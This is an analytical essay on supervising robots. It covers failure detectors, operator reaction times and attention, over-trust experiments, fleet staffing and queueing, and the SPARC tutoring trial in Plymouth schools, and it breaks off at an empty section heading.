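In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences. The language model was given only some of them. Over 50 trials, the robot completed the task 74% of the time, against a target of 75%, while a robot that never asked for help completed it 38% of the time. But the robot that could ask did so in 58% of its steps and 92% of its trials.

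The second robot moved around an office kitchen, picking up objects and putting them in drawers or bins. With a target of 85%, it chose the right plan 87% of the time and completed 76% of the tasks, asking for help in 67% of cases. Without help, it chose the right plan 62% of the time and completed 51% of the tasks. The guarantee covers the plan and assumes that the robot has identified the objects correctly and can carry out the action it chooses, so it doesn't cover errors such as dropping an apple.

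These rates are out of date, since they come from 2023 language models. A better model should ask less often about things it can work out, such as whether metal is safe in a microwave. However good the model, it would still have to ask which of two plastic bowls somebody wants when the instructions don't specify.

### Why 85% on average may be 45% for children

The guarantee holds on average over all the cases the robot meets. Suppose 80% of the instructions come from adults and the robot succeeds with 95% of those, while 20% come from children and it succeeds with 45%. The overall rate is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.85, which meets the 85% guarantee, but in a school where only pupils gave instructions, the robot would succeed with just 45% of them.

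The ranking argument also fails when new cases come from a different source. A company might collect its 99 cases from twelve-year-olds in a quiet room and then sell the tutor to kindergartens. The recognizer would probably assign lower confidence to the right answer for a five-year-old in a noisy class, so more of the new scores would exceed the threshold. The list would then omit the correct option more than 15% of the time, and the rule has no step to detect this.

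Collecting new cases restores the guarantee. Ren and colleagues needed about an hour and a half to label a set for single-step tasks, and about four hours to label 400 examples of tasks with several steps. Because a set could be unrepresentative by chance, they also tightened the threshold until the target would hold for 99% of the sets they might have drawn. Labeling would take longer in a school, because someone would have to record the children, with permission, and establish what each child meant.

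The method also relies on the person to answer truthfully and correctly. This is reasonable for an adult who wants lunch heated, but a five-year-old asked to choose between "twenty-four" and "thirty-four" may repeat the last number heard.

### Detecting a failure in progress

KnowNo has the robot ask for help before it moves, but a robot that has chosen the right bowl can still drop it. Many newer robots run on a learned policy, a program trained on examples that turns camera images into movements. Such a policy has no list of options to count, so researchers have built run-time failure detectors, which monitor the policy while it works and raise an alarm when a run starts to look like a failure.

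*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, a failure detector that learns only from successful runs. It measures how unusual the camera images and the robot's own state are compared with those runs, and some versions also use the movements the robot's control policy has planned. It leaves out failures because they are too varied to collect. For example, on the simple task of putting a square onto a peg, a single policy dropped the square early, dropped it late, left it tilted on the peg or never picked it up.

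*SAFE* (2025) describes a failure detector for vision-language-action models, which turn images and a written instruction into movements. The detector uses the model's internal features, the numbers the model computes while choosing a movement. It learns from successes and failures across several tasks, on the theory that failures look similar inside the model whatever the task. Working across tasks matters because these models completed 80% to 90% of the tasks they had trained on, but only 30% to 60% of new ones.

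Both detectors use a form of conformal prediction to set the alarm threshold. The researchers apply each detector to successful runs, record how its score changes over time and set the threshold above the usual range at each moment. The threshold changes during the run because grasping an object normally produces a different score from carrying it. If the researchers allow a false-alarm rate of 5%, at most 5% of successful runs should raise a false alarm, provided they resemble the runs used to set the threshold. The method doesn't guarantee a similar limit on missed failures because it uses only successful runs to set the threshold.

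Xu and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures the detector caught and the share of successes it did not flag. Guessing would score 50%. The best version in each test averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robot arms folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. A team that had to choose one version in advance would probably do somewhat worse. The detector sometimes relied on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, and made little use of the camera images, so it could miss a failure visible only in those images.

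*SAFE* instead measures the chance that its detector gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. In simulation, this was about 78% for tasks new to the detector and 81% to 82% for familiar ones.

Suppose a robot fails in 100 of 1,000 runs, and its detector catches 75% of failures but also raises a false alarm in 25% of successful runs. The detector catches 75 failures, misses 25 and raises 225 false alarms, so one alarm in four is real. If the robot improves until it fails in only 10 runs, the same detector would catch 7 or 8 failures and raise about 248 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 34 would be real. Failures would fall by 90%, but calls to the person would fall by only 15%, from 300 to 255, because most calls are false alarms. The operator could cut false alarms to 5% of successful runs by raising the detector's threshold, but it would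 then miss more failures and give later warnings.

The best versions of FAIL-Detect usually raised the alarm before an average successful run would have finished, while an older method in the same tests usually did so only afterwards. *SAFE* compares its alarms with the moment when a person watching judged that the run had failed or needed help, and finds that some may come before the failure. Others came after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper. An alarm after a slip is early enough if the robot is carrying a towel, but too late to prevent a spill if it is carrying a cup of hot tea.

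Changing the surroundings caused problems here too. Xu and colleagues started one real robot with a crumpled towel and an unfamiliar blue spatula, and gave another a green towel after training it on white and gray ones. With the threshold set under the original conditions, the detector at times flagged most runs as failures, including successful ones. Some of those successful runs were slow and jerky, so the alarms had some basis. Extra alarms are safer than missed failures, unless they become so frequent that the supervisor starts ignoring them.

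Both detectors were tested only on robot arms handling objects, so neither has been shown to work for a robot that teaches children or drives among pedestrians. Researchers can label a towel-folding run by checking whether the towel is folded, but a child can finish an exercise without understanding it. Without a way to tell which lessons went well, researchers have no successful lessons from which to set a threshold. Delivery robots have plenty of completed trips, but a trip that frightened a pedestrian may be counted as a success because the food arrived.

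### What a remote person cannot do

Even a prompt and correct alarm may leave too little time for a remote person to act. Jones (2026), in *Coco’s new delivery robot is hitting the streets, literally*, reports that the Coco 2 can travel at up to 13 miles per hour on streets and bike lanes, much faster than on the sidewalk. The distance it covers before a remote person does anything is

distance = speed × (handover time + reaction time)

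We assume that the connection takes 0.3 seconds to hand over control and that a person who is already watching takes 1.5 seconds to react. For a person who was busy with another robot, we assume 5 seconds, because they also have to take in a new scene. The table also includes 15 miles per hour, the approximate top speed that Coco's chief executive, Zach Rash, gives in an undated interview (Asplund, *Zach Rash & Daniel Singer, CEO & CBO of Coco Robotics*).

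| Speed | Distance if the person is already watching (1.8 s) | Distance if the person was busy elsewhere (5.3 s) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mph | 4.0 m | 11.8 m |
| 13 mph | 10.5 m | 30.8 m |
| 15 mph | 12.1 m | 35.5 m |

These distances leave out braking. If the robot slows by 3 meters per second every second, it needs almost another meter to stop from 5 miles per hour and 5.6 more meters from 13. A robot at 13 miles per hour reaches a child who steps out 5 meters ahead in less than a second, before even an attentive operator can react. A faster connection would hardly help, because most of the delay is the operator's reaction time. The robot therefore has to avoid collisions itself, using sensors and brakes that work without the connection.

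The remote person can help with slower decisions once the robot has stopped or slowed down. They can judge whether the curb lane is safe to use, tell a police officer why the robot is there, or send somebody to collect it. But they can't set an overturned robot upright or push one with dead motors off a railroad track.

Jones reports that Coco describes its new robot as fully autonomous, with no reliance on remote human drivers. In the interview with Asplund, Rash says the company will always have some remote operators, because nobody wants a fleet that can't get help when it runs into trouble. The two statements are compatible if the operators answer calls instead of driving. Rash hopes to assign each operator about ten robots, which would put most calls in the right-hand column of the table.

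Higher speeds also make the safe stop harder to design. People can usually walk around a robot that halts on a sidewalk, but in a bike lane it may stop in front of a cyclist only a few meters behind. There, the robot has to choose between braking and pulling over before anyone has answered its call.

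## What a supervisor can catch, and over how many robots

A person can catch a silent failure only by watching at the right moment and noticing that something is wrong. People are bad at this when a machine rarely fails, and someone responsible for ten robots can give each one very little attention.

### Why people watch reliable machines badly

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained much of the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She pointed out that designers often automate a task because they think the human operator is unreliable, and then ask that operator to check that the machine is working. Her examples come mainly from process plants, with some from aircraft. She cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on something for more than about half an hour if very little happens.

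Many lessons last longer than half an hour, and so does a delivery operator's shift. Requiring operators to keep a log, once a standard way to hold their attention, may not help. Bainbridge observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A teacher who had to tick a box every five minutes to confirm that the robot was working could easily tick it without checking.

A supervisor also has to know what correct behavior looks like. Bainbridge argues that when a computer weighs more factors than a person could check, and does so faster, the person can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. Any teacher can check how the tutor marked 62 − 38, but if the tutor moves a child on to harder problems after analyzing two weeks of her answers, the teacher can't repeat that analysis during a lesson.

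Even a supervisor who notices a failure may handle it badly. Bainbridge describes plant operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but a remote assistant who takes over a stuck robot has only a few seconds to do so. Manual skills also fade without use, and a takeover demands more skill than ordinary operation because it tends to come when something unusual has happened. Bainbridge mentions a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. Teachers keep their skills because they teach every day, but a delivery company's newer operators may never have driven a robot long enough to develop theirs.

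Strauch (2017), a retired employee of the US National Transportation Safety Board, reviewed the influence of Bainbridge's paper and wrote that three more decades of research had not solved these problems.

Boredom describes the remote operator's difficulty better than the teacher's, because a teacher has too much to attend to. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on complacency, which here means checking an automated system less than it needs. They conclude that it occurs when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A teacher with one child at the robot and 24 others at their desks is in that position. She is partly right to neglect the robot, since the other children probably need her more, but she is complacent if she checks it less often than its failures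 justify.

In other experiments, automation suddenly stopped working and people had to take the task back. In general, the more of a task the machine does, the better the results while it works and the worse people do after it breaks down. The loss seems to be largest when the machine has been choosing the actions, and smaller when it has only been gathering and presenting information. If the same holds for robots, a teacher who picks each of the tutor's responses from a list would cope better with a breakdown than one who only watches the tutor choose.

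A supervisor's attention will probably decline as a robot improves, but nobody can tell from experiments or driving research how far it will decline in a classroom. Jamieson and Skraaning, discussing 18 automation experiments, have reservations about using experimental data to predict performance in any reasonably complex system. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on partly self-driving cars as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the system was on, but the literature as a whole did not agree.

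### Rare failures are easy to miss

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) studied a related problem in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. People looked for targets in a long series of images. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

When targets are rare, people can miss a larger share of them but fewer in total. In 1,000 images, missing 7% of 500 targets means 35 misses, while missing 30% of 10 targets means 3. Similarly, a robot that failed one-fiftieth as often would be safer overall, even if its supervisor were four times as likely to miss each failure.

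But the total number of misses can rise when a particular kind of target is extremely rare. Mitroff and Biggs analyzed millions of searches in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, which the Association for Psychological Science summarizes in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If items appeared at exactly 1% and 0.15%, 10,000 searches would contain 100 of a more common item, of which players would miss 8, and 15 of a rarer item, of which they would miss 11. This comparison is rough because the percentages are averages over many items, and some of the rare ones may have been harder to see.

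Supervisors get most of their experience from common failures. An operator who frees robots from curbs 20 times a day learns to look for robots that have stopped. A robot moving smoothly toward a police line appears to be working normally, and the operator may never have seen a robot approach one.

Whether these findings apply to robots depends partly on why people miss rare targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes one explanation, that people get used to pressing the "absent" key and press it too soon. A robot's supervisor has no such key, so this cause would disappear, but mind wandering would remain. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a T among L shapes, with a target in either 10% or 50% of 1,420 displays. After a quarter of the displays, the program asked whether they had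 been thinking about the search or about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity.

That experiment used simple shapes, online volunteers and people's own reports of their thoughts. But people who search for a living also do badly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Teachers and delivery operators, who get less training in watching, are unlikely to do much better.

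### People who follow a robot that has just failed

Pupils and passers-by might catch some of what the supervisor misses, but only if they doubt the robot when they should. Over-trust means relying on a robot more than its reliability warrants, and the best-known evidence for it comes from a staged fire.

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, each volunteer met a robot in an ordinary task and then had to decide whether to follow it in an emergency. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which had "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, as it led the volunteer to a conference room. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. For others, it stopped, and an experimenter said it had broken down. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial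 smoke, which set off the alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway the volunteer had come in through.

All 26 people in the main part of the experiment followed the robot, including those it had already led astray. Across the whole project of 42 volunteers, people questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed it toward a dark room blocked by furniture.

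The researchers had expected the earlier mistakes to make people trust the robot less, as mistakes had in simulations. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016) report that in their past experiments people could lose much of their trust in a robot after a single mistake. In a simulated office evacuation with 319 people, the robot could restore trust with an apology, a promise to do better or an extra reason to trust it. These worked when the robot offered them while asking people to trust it again, but not immediately after the mistake.

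The researchers suggest that real smoke produced the opposite result because the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. The volunteers may also have been trusting the university more than the robot. They knew they were in a study and could reasonably assume that nobody would let the study's own robot lead them into a fire. A school robot would benefit from similar trust, because children assume that the school has checked it.

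Explanations also make people more likely to follow a robot, as *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) found in a simulated evacuation where the robot's directions differed from the movement of the crowd. A robot that runs on a language model can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything, including a mistake.

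Another experiment tested whether people would let an unknown robot into a locked building. Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017), in *Piggybacking Robots*, placed a small wheeled robot at the secure doors of two Harvard dormitories on evenings in March 2016. Signs at the doors told residents not to let strangers in behind them, and less than a week before the study residents had received an email about thieves who got in that way. A hidden operator made the robot ask, "Would you let me in?" The 72 trials involved 108 participants, alone or in groups.

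| What the robot asked | People alone who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| To leave the building | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| To enter, with no explanation | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| To enter, carrying cookies for a fictional delivery company | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

Only 19% of people on their own let the plain robot in, but 76% did when it had a box of cookies and a company name. Groups were also much more willing than individuals to let the plain robot in, perhaps because each person left the decision to the others or because it was more fun with friends. A robot surrounded by a class of children might therefore meet less resistance than a robot with one child.

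Some participants said they had wondered whether the robot was carrying a bomb. Seven of the eight individuals who said this let it in anyway, as did six of the seven groups. Booth and colleagues treat every decision to let the robot in as over-trust, which they define as a belief that the robot won't deceive people or put them at risk. That definition fits these participants badly, since they had thought of a serious risk. They may instead have acted out of politeness or curiosity, or they may not have taken the thought of a bomb seriously.

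The robot was not unusually persuasive, either. In a 1999 exercise cited by Booth and colleagues, undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. For supervision, people's motives matter less than what they do. If most people help a robot with a company's name on it, even when they have doubts, a school or an operator can't count on them to stop it.

### A tenfold better robot and half as many accidents

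As an invented example, suppose a robot fails 100 times in 1,000 hours and an attentive supervisor catches 90% of the failures, missing 10. The manufacturer then improves the robot until it fails only 10 times in 1,000 hours. With just one failure every 100 hours, the supervisor becomes less attentive and catches half, missing 5. The robot fails a tenth as often, but the number of missed failures falls only by half.

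| | Failures per 1,000 hours | Share caught | Failures that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original robot, supervised | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| Improved robot, supervised | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Improved robot, unsupervised | 10 | 0% | 10 |

The robot now fails a tenth as often, but half as many failures get through as before. Removing the supervisor would double that number, leaving the public no safer than it was with the old, supervised robot, although the company would save the supervisor's wages. With a smaller improvement, more failures could get through than before even with a supervisor, as happened with the arithmetic tutor when its teacher went to help other children.

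The same figures support an argument for withdrawing the supervisor. With the original robot, the supervisor caught 90 failures in 1,000 hours, or one every 11 hours. With the improved robot, the supervisor catches one every 200 hours. At $20 an hour, the cost of each caught failure rises from about $220 to $4,000. That is worth paying to keep a robot from hitting a child, but not to prevent one misleading hint about subtraction. The case for keeping a supervisor therefore depends on which kinds of failure remain after the improvement, and the total number of failures doesn't show this.

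A teacher who is already in the room costs the school nothing extra, though supervising the robot leaves her less attention for the other pupils. The argument about wages applies mainly to remote operators and to adults hired specifically to sit with the robot.

### What might keep a supervisor alert

The remedy with the most experimental support is to make failures seem less rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* describes experiments that inserted short bursts with many targets into a long search, and told people after each image in the burst whether they had been right. Afterwards people were more willing to report a target, even when targets had become rare again. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that one research group tried seven remedies and only these bursts raised detection. They also increased false alarms. Having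 two people search together, or making people respond more slowly, did not help.

Bainbridge objects to deliberately making the machine itself fail more often, arguing that the operator will stop trusting it. Staging failures also seems wrong when the robot is working with a child, who would receive the bad hint. A delivery company could avoid both problems by showing its operators recorded failures between live calls and telling them afterwards which ones they missed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* presents inserted test items as a remedy, but also calls the effect hard to reduce.

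Test items take up the operator's time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting them did not lead to more detections than having two people screen each image. For robots, a second watcher would double the wage bill, so inserted recordings might still be better value if they achieve a similar result. Nobody seems to have compared the two with robot operators.

Motivation has some effect on how well people spot rare targets. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people's own interest in the task helped them miss fewer rare targets, as did false feedback, which means telling people they missed targets that were never there. A school or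 an employer probably couldn't give false feedback for long without the supervisors finding out, and they would then have reason to ignore all feedback.

Bainbridge's recommendations rest more on argument than on trials. She says an automatic alarm has to do the basic monitoring for unlikely events because a person can't. This leaves open who would notice if the alarm stopped working, a question she raises herself, and it doesn't address silent failures.

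Bainbridge's principle that automatic systems should fail in obvious ways is more useful here. The arithmetic tutor could show each answer it hears in large digits before responding. The software would still mishear "twenty-four", but the girl would see a 34 on the screen and could object, as could a teacher at the next table. The robot would not need to detect its own error. Similarly, a delivery robot could draw its intended path on the operator's video feed, so that a line running through a bus shelter would stand out. Both displays help only if someone looks at them, and Bainbridge notes that control-room operators stop watching displays once the machine has proved reliable.

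Bainbridge also suggests giving operators a short period of manual control in each shift, or practice on a simulator where that is impossible. A delivery operator could drive one robot by hand for 15 minutes a day, which would at least maintain the skill of freeing a stuck robot. A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommends teaching general strategies instead of fixed responses. She concludes that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get so little practice at work. A company that buys better robots to save money on staff may therefore have to spend more on training the operators it keeps.

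### How many robots one person can help

Suppose that a robot works alone for 20 minutes on average and then needs one minute of help. The number of robots that one person can keep working is called fan-out, and its usual formula is

fan-out = (time a robot works alone / time it needs help) + 1

which gives 20 / 1 + 1 = 21. While one robot gets its minute of help, the other 20 are working, and each needs its minute just as the person finishes with the one before.

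Robots don't take turns so neatly. Two may call in the same minute, after which nobody calls for five. A simple queueing model assumes that calls arrive at random and that some take longer than others. If b is the share of the operator's time that calls take up, then

average wait = average help time × b / (1 − b)

Ten robots that each need a minute of help every 20 minutes take up half of the operator's time, so b is 0.5 and the average wait is 1 minute. Sixteen robots take up 80% of the operator's time, and the average wait is 4 minutes. Adding 60% more robots makes the wait four times as long because the operator has less idle time to catch up.

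The formula overstates the wait in a small fleet because it assumes that calls keep coming at the same rate while robots are waiting, but a waiting robot can't get into new trouble and call again. Correcting for this reduces the average wait to about 0.6 minutes with 10 robots and 1.6 minutes with 16. With or without the correction, the wait becomes unacceptable well before one operator has 21 robots, at least if a robot is blocking a wheelchair user on a narrow sidewalk.

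The time for each call should include the time the operator takes to understand the scene. If this adds 30 seconds, each call lasts 1.5 minutes and the ceiling falls from 21 robots to 14. With ten robots, the average wait under the simple formula rises from 1 minute to 4.5 minutes. Thirty seconds is probably optimistic, since some plant operators arrived half an hour early to get a feel for the process.

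Fan-out also leaves out failures that a robot doesn't report. An operator who helps 21 robots spends the whole shift answering calls and has no time to watch for these silent failures. With ten robots, calls take up half of each hour. If the operator divides the other 30 minutes equally among the robots, watching one at a time, each is watched for 3 minutes an hour, so the operator has roughly a 5% chance of seeing a silent failure that lasts a few seconds. The operator could put all ten videos on one screen, but would then have to spot a rare event among ten moving pictures.

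The formula can also give a higher ceiling when robots get worse at detecting trouble. If a software change makes each robot overlook half the problems that used to trigger a call, it works alone for 40 minutes between calls, and the ceiling rises from 21 robots to 41. But half of the problems now reach the public without a call. A fan-out figure is therefore of little use without an independent count of the failures that the robots didn't report.

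### When many robots fail at once

Robots often get into trouble together, but the queueing model assumes that they do so independently. A snowfall, a mobile network outage or a faulty software update affects every robot in the area at once, and one deployment error crowded a Chicago sidewalk with Coco's robots.

If all ten robots stop together and each needs a minute of the operator's time, the last one waits 9 minutes and the average wait is 4.5 minutes. The calls may also take longer than usual because the problem is new to the operator. If the problem cuts the operator's connection, no calls arrive.

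Large companies can shorten ordinary waits by pooling their operators. When ten operators share 100 robots, there are still ten robots per operator, but each call goes to whoever is free. If each robot needs a minute of help every 20 minutes, the average wait falls from about a minute with one operator for ten robots to less than half a second with the pool, because all ten operators are very unlikely to be busy at once. This is a strong argument for a shared control room over one operator per neighborhood.

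However, pooling does not shorten the wait when all the robots fail at once. If a bad update stops all 100 robots, each operator has ten to restart, and the average wait is 4.5 minutes again. A company that took measurements only on ordinary days would conclude that it had far more operators than it needed, and might assign 18 robots to each. Ordinary days would still go smoothly, but the next bad update would leave robots standing for an average of 8.5 minutes, some of them perhaps in the road.

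A company can limit the damage by updating a few robots at a time, keeping spare staff on call and sending robots home before a storm. These measures cost money even when nothing goes wrong, so they are easy to cut.

### Operators behind robots in a station and a mall

Researchers in Japan tested social robots in public, with human operators as backup, well before language models made conversation easier. Shiomi, Sakamoto and colleagues (2008), in *A Semi-Autonomous Communication Robot*, put a humanoid robot in a train station to greet passengers and give directions. Software detected situations the robot couldn't handle and prompted an operator to take over.

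The operator controlled the robot 25% of the time, and the system successfully guided 68% of the passengers. By the fan-out formula, one operator could supervise at most four robots that each work alone 75% of the time. The software called the operator in 85% of the situations that needed one, so an operator who only answered calls would have missed the other 15%.

In *A Communication Robot in a Shopping Mall*, Kanda, Shiomi and colleagues (2010) describe a 25-day trial, with 2,642 interactions, in which a robot chatted with visitors, recommended shops and gave directions. A human operator replaced speech recognition, which was too unreliable in the noisy mall, and supplied knowledge the robot lacked. Teleoperation gradually decreased during the trial. The trial shows that visitors accepted a robot with an operator behind it, but because a person was listening throughout, it doesn't show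 that the robot could have managed with only occasional help.

A robot talking to someone needs help much sooner than one making a delivery. A parcel can arrive a minute late, but a passenger who has asked for the right platform will probably walk off in that time. Suppose a guide robot works alone for 2 minutes and then needs 15 seconds of help. The fan-out ceiling is nine robots per supervisor, but under the corrected queueing model the limit is only two if the average wait for help must stay below 3 seconds.

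*Teleoperation of Multiple Social Robots* (Glas, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) describes a system that let one operator support four robots in conversations at the same time. The system spaced out the parts of the conversations most likely to need a person, so that two robots seldom needed the operator at once. Designers of robot tutors could do something similar by having one robot set a written exercise while another asks a spoken question. However, the system was tested mostly in a laboratory, and it is harder to control when a six-year-old asks a question than when a volunteer does.

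Today's speech recognition and language models would probably reduce the operator's share of the work in all these systems. They would help less in the 15% of cases where the robot didn't realize it needed help.

### What delivery companies say about their staffing

Delivery companies tend to describe their robots' autonomy in more detail than the work of their human operators. Coco has said that its new robot doesn't rely on remote drivers, that human safety pilots monitor its robots in real time, and that it hopes to have about ten robots per operator. One operator could plausibly answer calls for help from ten robots. The operator would have at least half of each hour free if each robot needed no more than 3 minutes of help in that hour.

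Ten robots per pilot is much less convincing for real-time monitoring. Even a pilot who never had to answer a call could give each robot only 6 minutes of undivided attention an hour. These statements don't include how many robots a pilot watches now, or whether the pilot watches them continuously or only after an alert.

Starship has said for years that its robots are about 99% autonomous. The number of operators they need depends on what that percentage measures. If a robot drives itself for 99% of its working time, one operator could supervise at most 100 robots. If it drives itself for 99% of the distance, the limit could be far lower, because a robot covers almost no distance while it is stuck at a curb and an operator is trying to free it. If each robot were stuck like this for 6 minutes of every hour, one operator could supervise at most ten, even though the robots could still be 99%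 autonomous by distance.

Serve describes its robots as capable of Level 4 autonomy, an industry term for a vehicle that can drive without a person under defined conditions. The company is publicly traded, and the measures it reports to investors have included the number of robots active each day and the hours they were available to make deliveries. These measures help investors judge how much the fleet could deliver, but they don't show how many people were supervising the robots during those hours or how often a supervisor had to step in.

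The most useful additional figures for making the claims comparable would be the number of robots per operator in the busiest hour, the typical and longest waits for help, and the share of serious incidents that staff learned about from a member of the public. Where the law sets no limit on robots per operator, these figures would be the main evidence of whether a company has enough staff.

More staff could have helped the robot on the railroad tracks in Miami if it was waiting in a queue for an operator, but Coco's public explanation doesn't make clear whether it was.

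## Whether correcting a robot reduces the supervision it needs

When a teacher corrects a robot tutor, she stops a mistake and produces training data. The software can store the situation, the action the robot was about to take and the action she chose instead. It can also store her approvals, which mark choices worth repeating. A robot that learns from these examples should choose better, so the teacher should have less to correct each week. This appeals to schools because the teacher trains the robot during ordinary lessons, without programming anything.

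The argument that correction reduces supervision depends on people correcting a robot's mistakes and otherwise leaving it alone. In one test in English primary schools, the teacher corrected the robot about as often at the end as at the beginning, partly because she vetoed suggestions she considered good.

### How SPARC learns from a teacher

*Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance* (Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues, 2019) reported the first trial of SPARC (Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies) with people. Earlier trials had used simulations, or a second robot in place of a child.

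The robot starts with no behavior of its own, and the teacher picks every action on a tablet. It learns from each choice and soon begins to propose actions. The teacher can approve a proposal, cancel it or pick something else. If she does nothing, the robot carries out the proposal after a short delay, so she would never have to touch the tablet if every proposal were right.

The learning method is simple. Each stored example contains an action, a description of the situation and a reward, which is 1 if the teacher chose or approved the action and −1 if she refused it. She can also mark which features of the situation mattered, so that the robot ignores the rest. Twice a second, the robot finds the stored example of each action that most resembles the present situation and calculates

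expected reward = similarity × reward

Suppose the present situation has a similarity of 0.9 to one in which the teacher approved encouragement, and 0.95 to one in which she refused congratulations. Encouragement scores 0.9 and congratulations −0.95, so the robot proposes encouragement if 0.9 is above its current threshold for making a proposal.

### The trial in two Plymouth schools

The researchers tested 75 children aged 8 to 10 in two primary schools in Plymouth, England. Each child sat across a large touchscreen from a small humanoid robot and played a game about food webs. The child had to keep ten animals alive by moving them to the right food, and a round ended when three had run out of energy. Each child played four rounds and took a knowledge test before, halfway through and after the game.

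The robot was passive for 25 children, giving instructions at the start and no help during play. For another 25 it was supervised and learned from the teacher as it went. For the last 25 it was autonomous and carried out its own proposals, which nobody could veto. The robot represented the situation with 210 numbers, such as each animal's energy and the time since the child last touched something. It had 655 possible actions, including moving a particular animal closer to its food, reminding the child of the rules and offering praise.

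The teacher was a doctoral student in psychology who knew little about machine learning and didn't know what the researchers expected to find. She taught the robot for a little over three hours in total.

The autonomous robot copied its supervisor's timing well. For each of the five types of action that the researchers could compare, it waited about as long after the child had last fed an animal as it had under supervision. It was less good at copying how often she chose each type of action, with clear differences for four of the five. *LEADOR* (Winkle, Senft and Lemaignan, 2021) later described the frequencies as similar, but the original statistics don't support that.

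Children with either active robot found more correct animal-food pairs than children with the passive one, and the autonomous robot did as well on this measure as the supervised one. Senft told the magazine Teacher that play improved by up to 10% or 30%, depending on the measure.

Neither active robot improved what the children learned. The researchers measured learning gain as the share of missing knowledge that a child picked up:

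learning gain = (final score − first score) / (maximum score − first score)

The average was 0.12 with the passive robot, 0.11 with the supervised one and 0.14 with the autonomous one, and the differences were too small to be meaningful. The children learned something from the game, but the robot's help apparently added nothing that the tests could detect. The robot had learned to give much the same help as its teacher, which is impressive after three hours, but a school would want evidence that the help was useful. Senft and colleagues concede that a robot with hand-written rules, or even one that acted at random, might have done as well.

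### Twenty-five sessions without fewer corrections

The researchers expected that as the robot learned, the teacher would accept more of its proposals, reject fewer, and start fewer actions herself. All three numbers stayed roughly constant across the 25 sessions.

A log of the first minute with the 23rd child, near the end of training, records eight proposals from the robot. The teacher approved two, replaced two with actions of her own and told the robot to wait on the other four. She also started one action unprompted. When the robot proposed congratulating the child, she told it to wait, then had it congratulate the child a second and a half later. Either the proposal came slightly too early, or she preferred to make the decision herself.

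Her diary suggests she often did prefer that. In the first three sessions she mostly ignored the proposals, writing that she dismissed them "more than I actually want to". From about the fourth session she paid them more attention but gave them little credit. From about the twelfth she let more of them through, though she noted in session 13 that the robot often suggested good things and that she had been skipping them automatically. She said that even after many sessions she still tended to block valid suggestions.

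The robot's teacher nevertheless reported that her workload had fallen. She had learned to type notes on a laptop while watching the tablet. At least some of the drop therefore came from her own practice, and a new teacher taking over the same robot would have to learn those skills too.

Vetoing good suggestions also trains the robot badly. A plain refusal gives the action a reward of −1, so a teacher who skips good proposals out of habit teaches the robot to avoid them. The robot then proposes worse actions, which gives her more reason to skip them.

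The number of corrections stayed constant, but the robot may no longer have needed them. When the researchers took away the teacher's veto, the next 25 children played about as well as before, so many of her late corrections probably made little difference to the game. But the number of animals fed is a crude measure of tutoring, and it wouldn't show whether the robot had praised a child at an awkward moment.

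Senft and colleagues mainly blame the frequency of the robot's proposals, which sometimes left the teacher no time to judge each one. The problem is worse because the robot treats silence as consent. A bad proposal goes ahead unless she reacts within the delay, so the safe habit is to cancel everything.

This explanation fits the diary, but it is based on one teacher, and another might have trusted the robot sooner or never. The autonomous condition also doesn't show that a school could leave the robot alone with a child after 25 sessions. For ethical reasons, the teacher and a second researcher stayed in the room during every session, out of the child's view. The teacher had also sat with each child through the tutorial.

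SPARC is meant to need fewer corrections as the robot's behavior improves, which would reduce the supervisor's workload. Senft told *Teacher* that this happens, but his own data did not show it. He imagined a class with one teacher, six robots and 20 children. In the logged minute, the teacher made seven inputs besides her two approvals. At that pace, six robots would need 42 inputs a minute from someone who was also meant to be teaching. One minute is thin evidence, but the number would have to fall a long way before the arrangement became practical.

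### A gym coach that never learned to keep quiet

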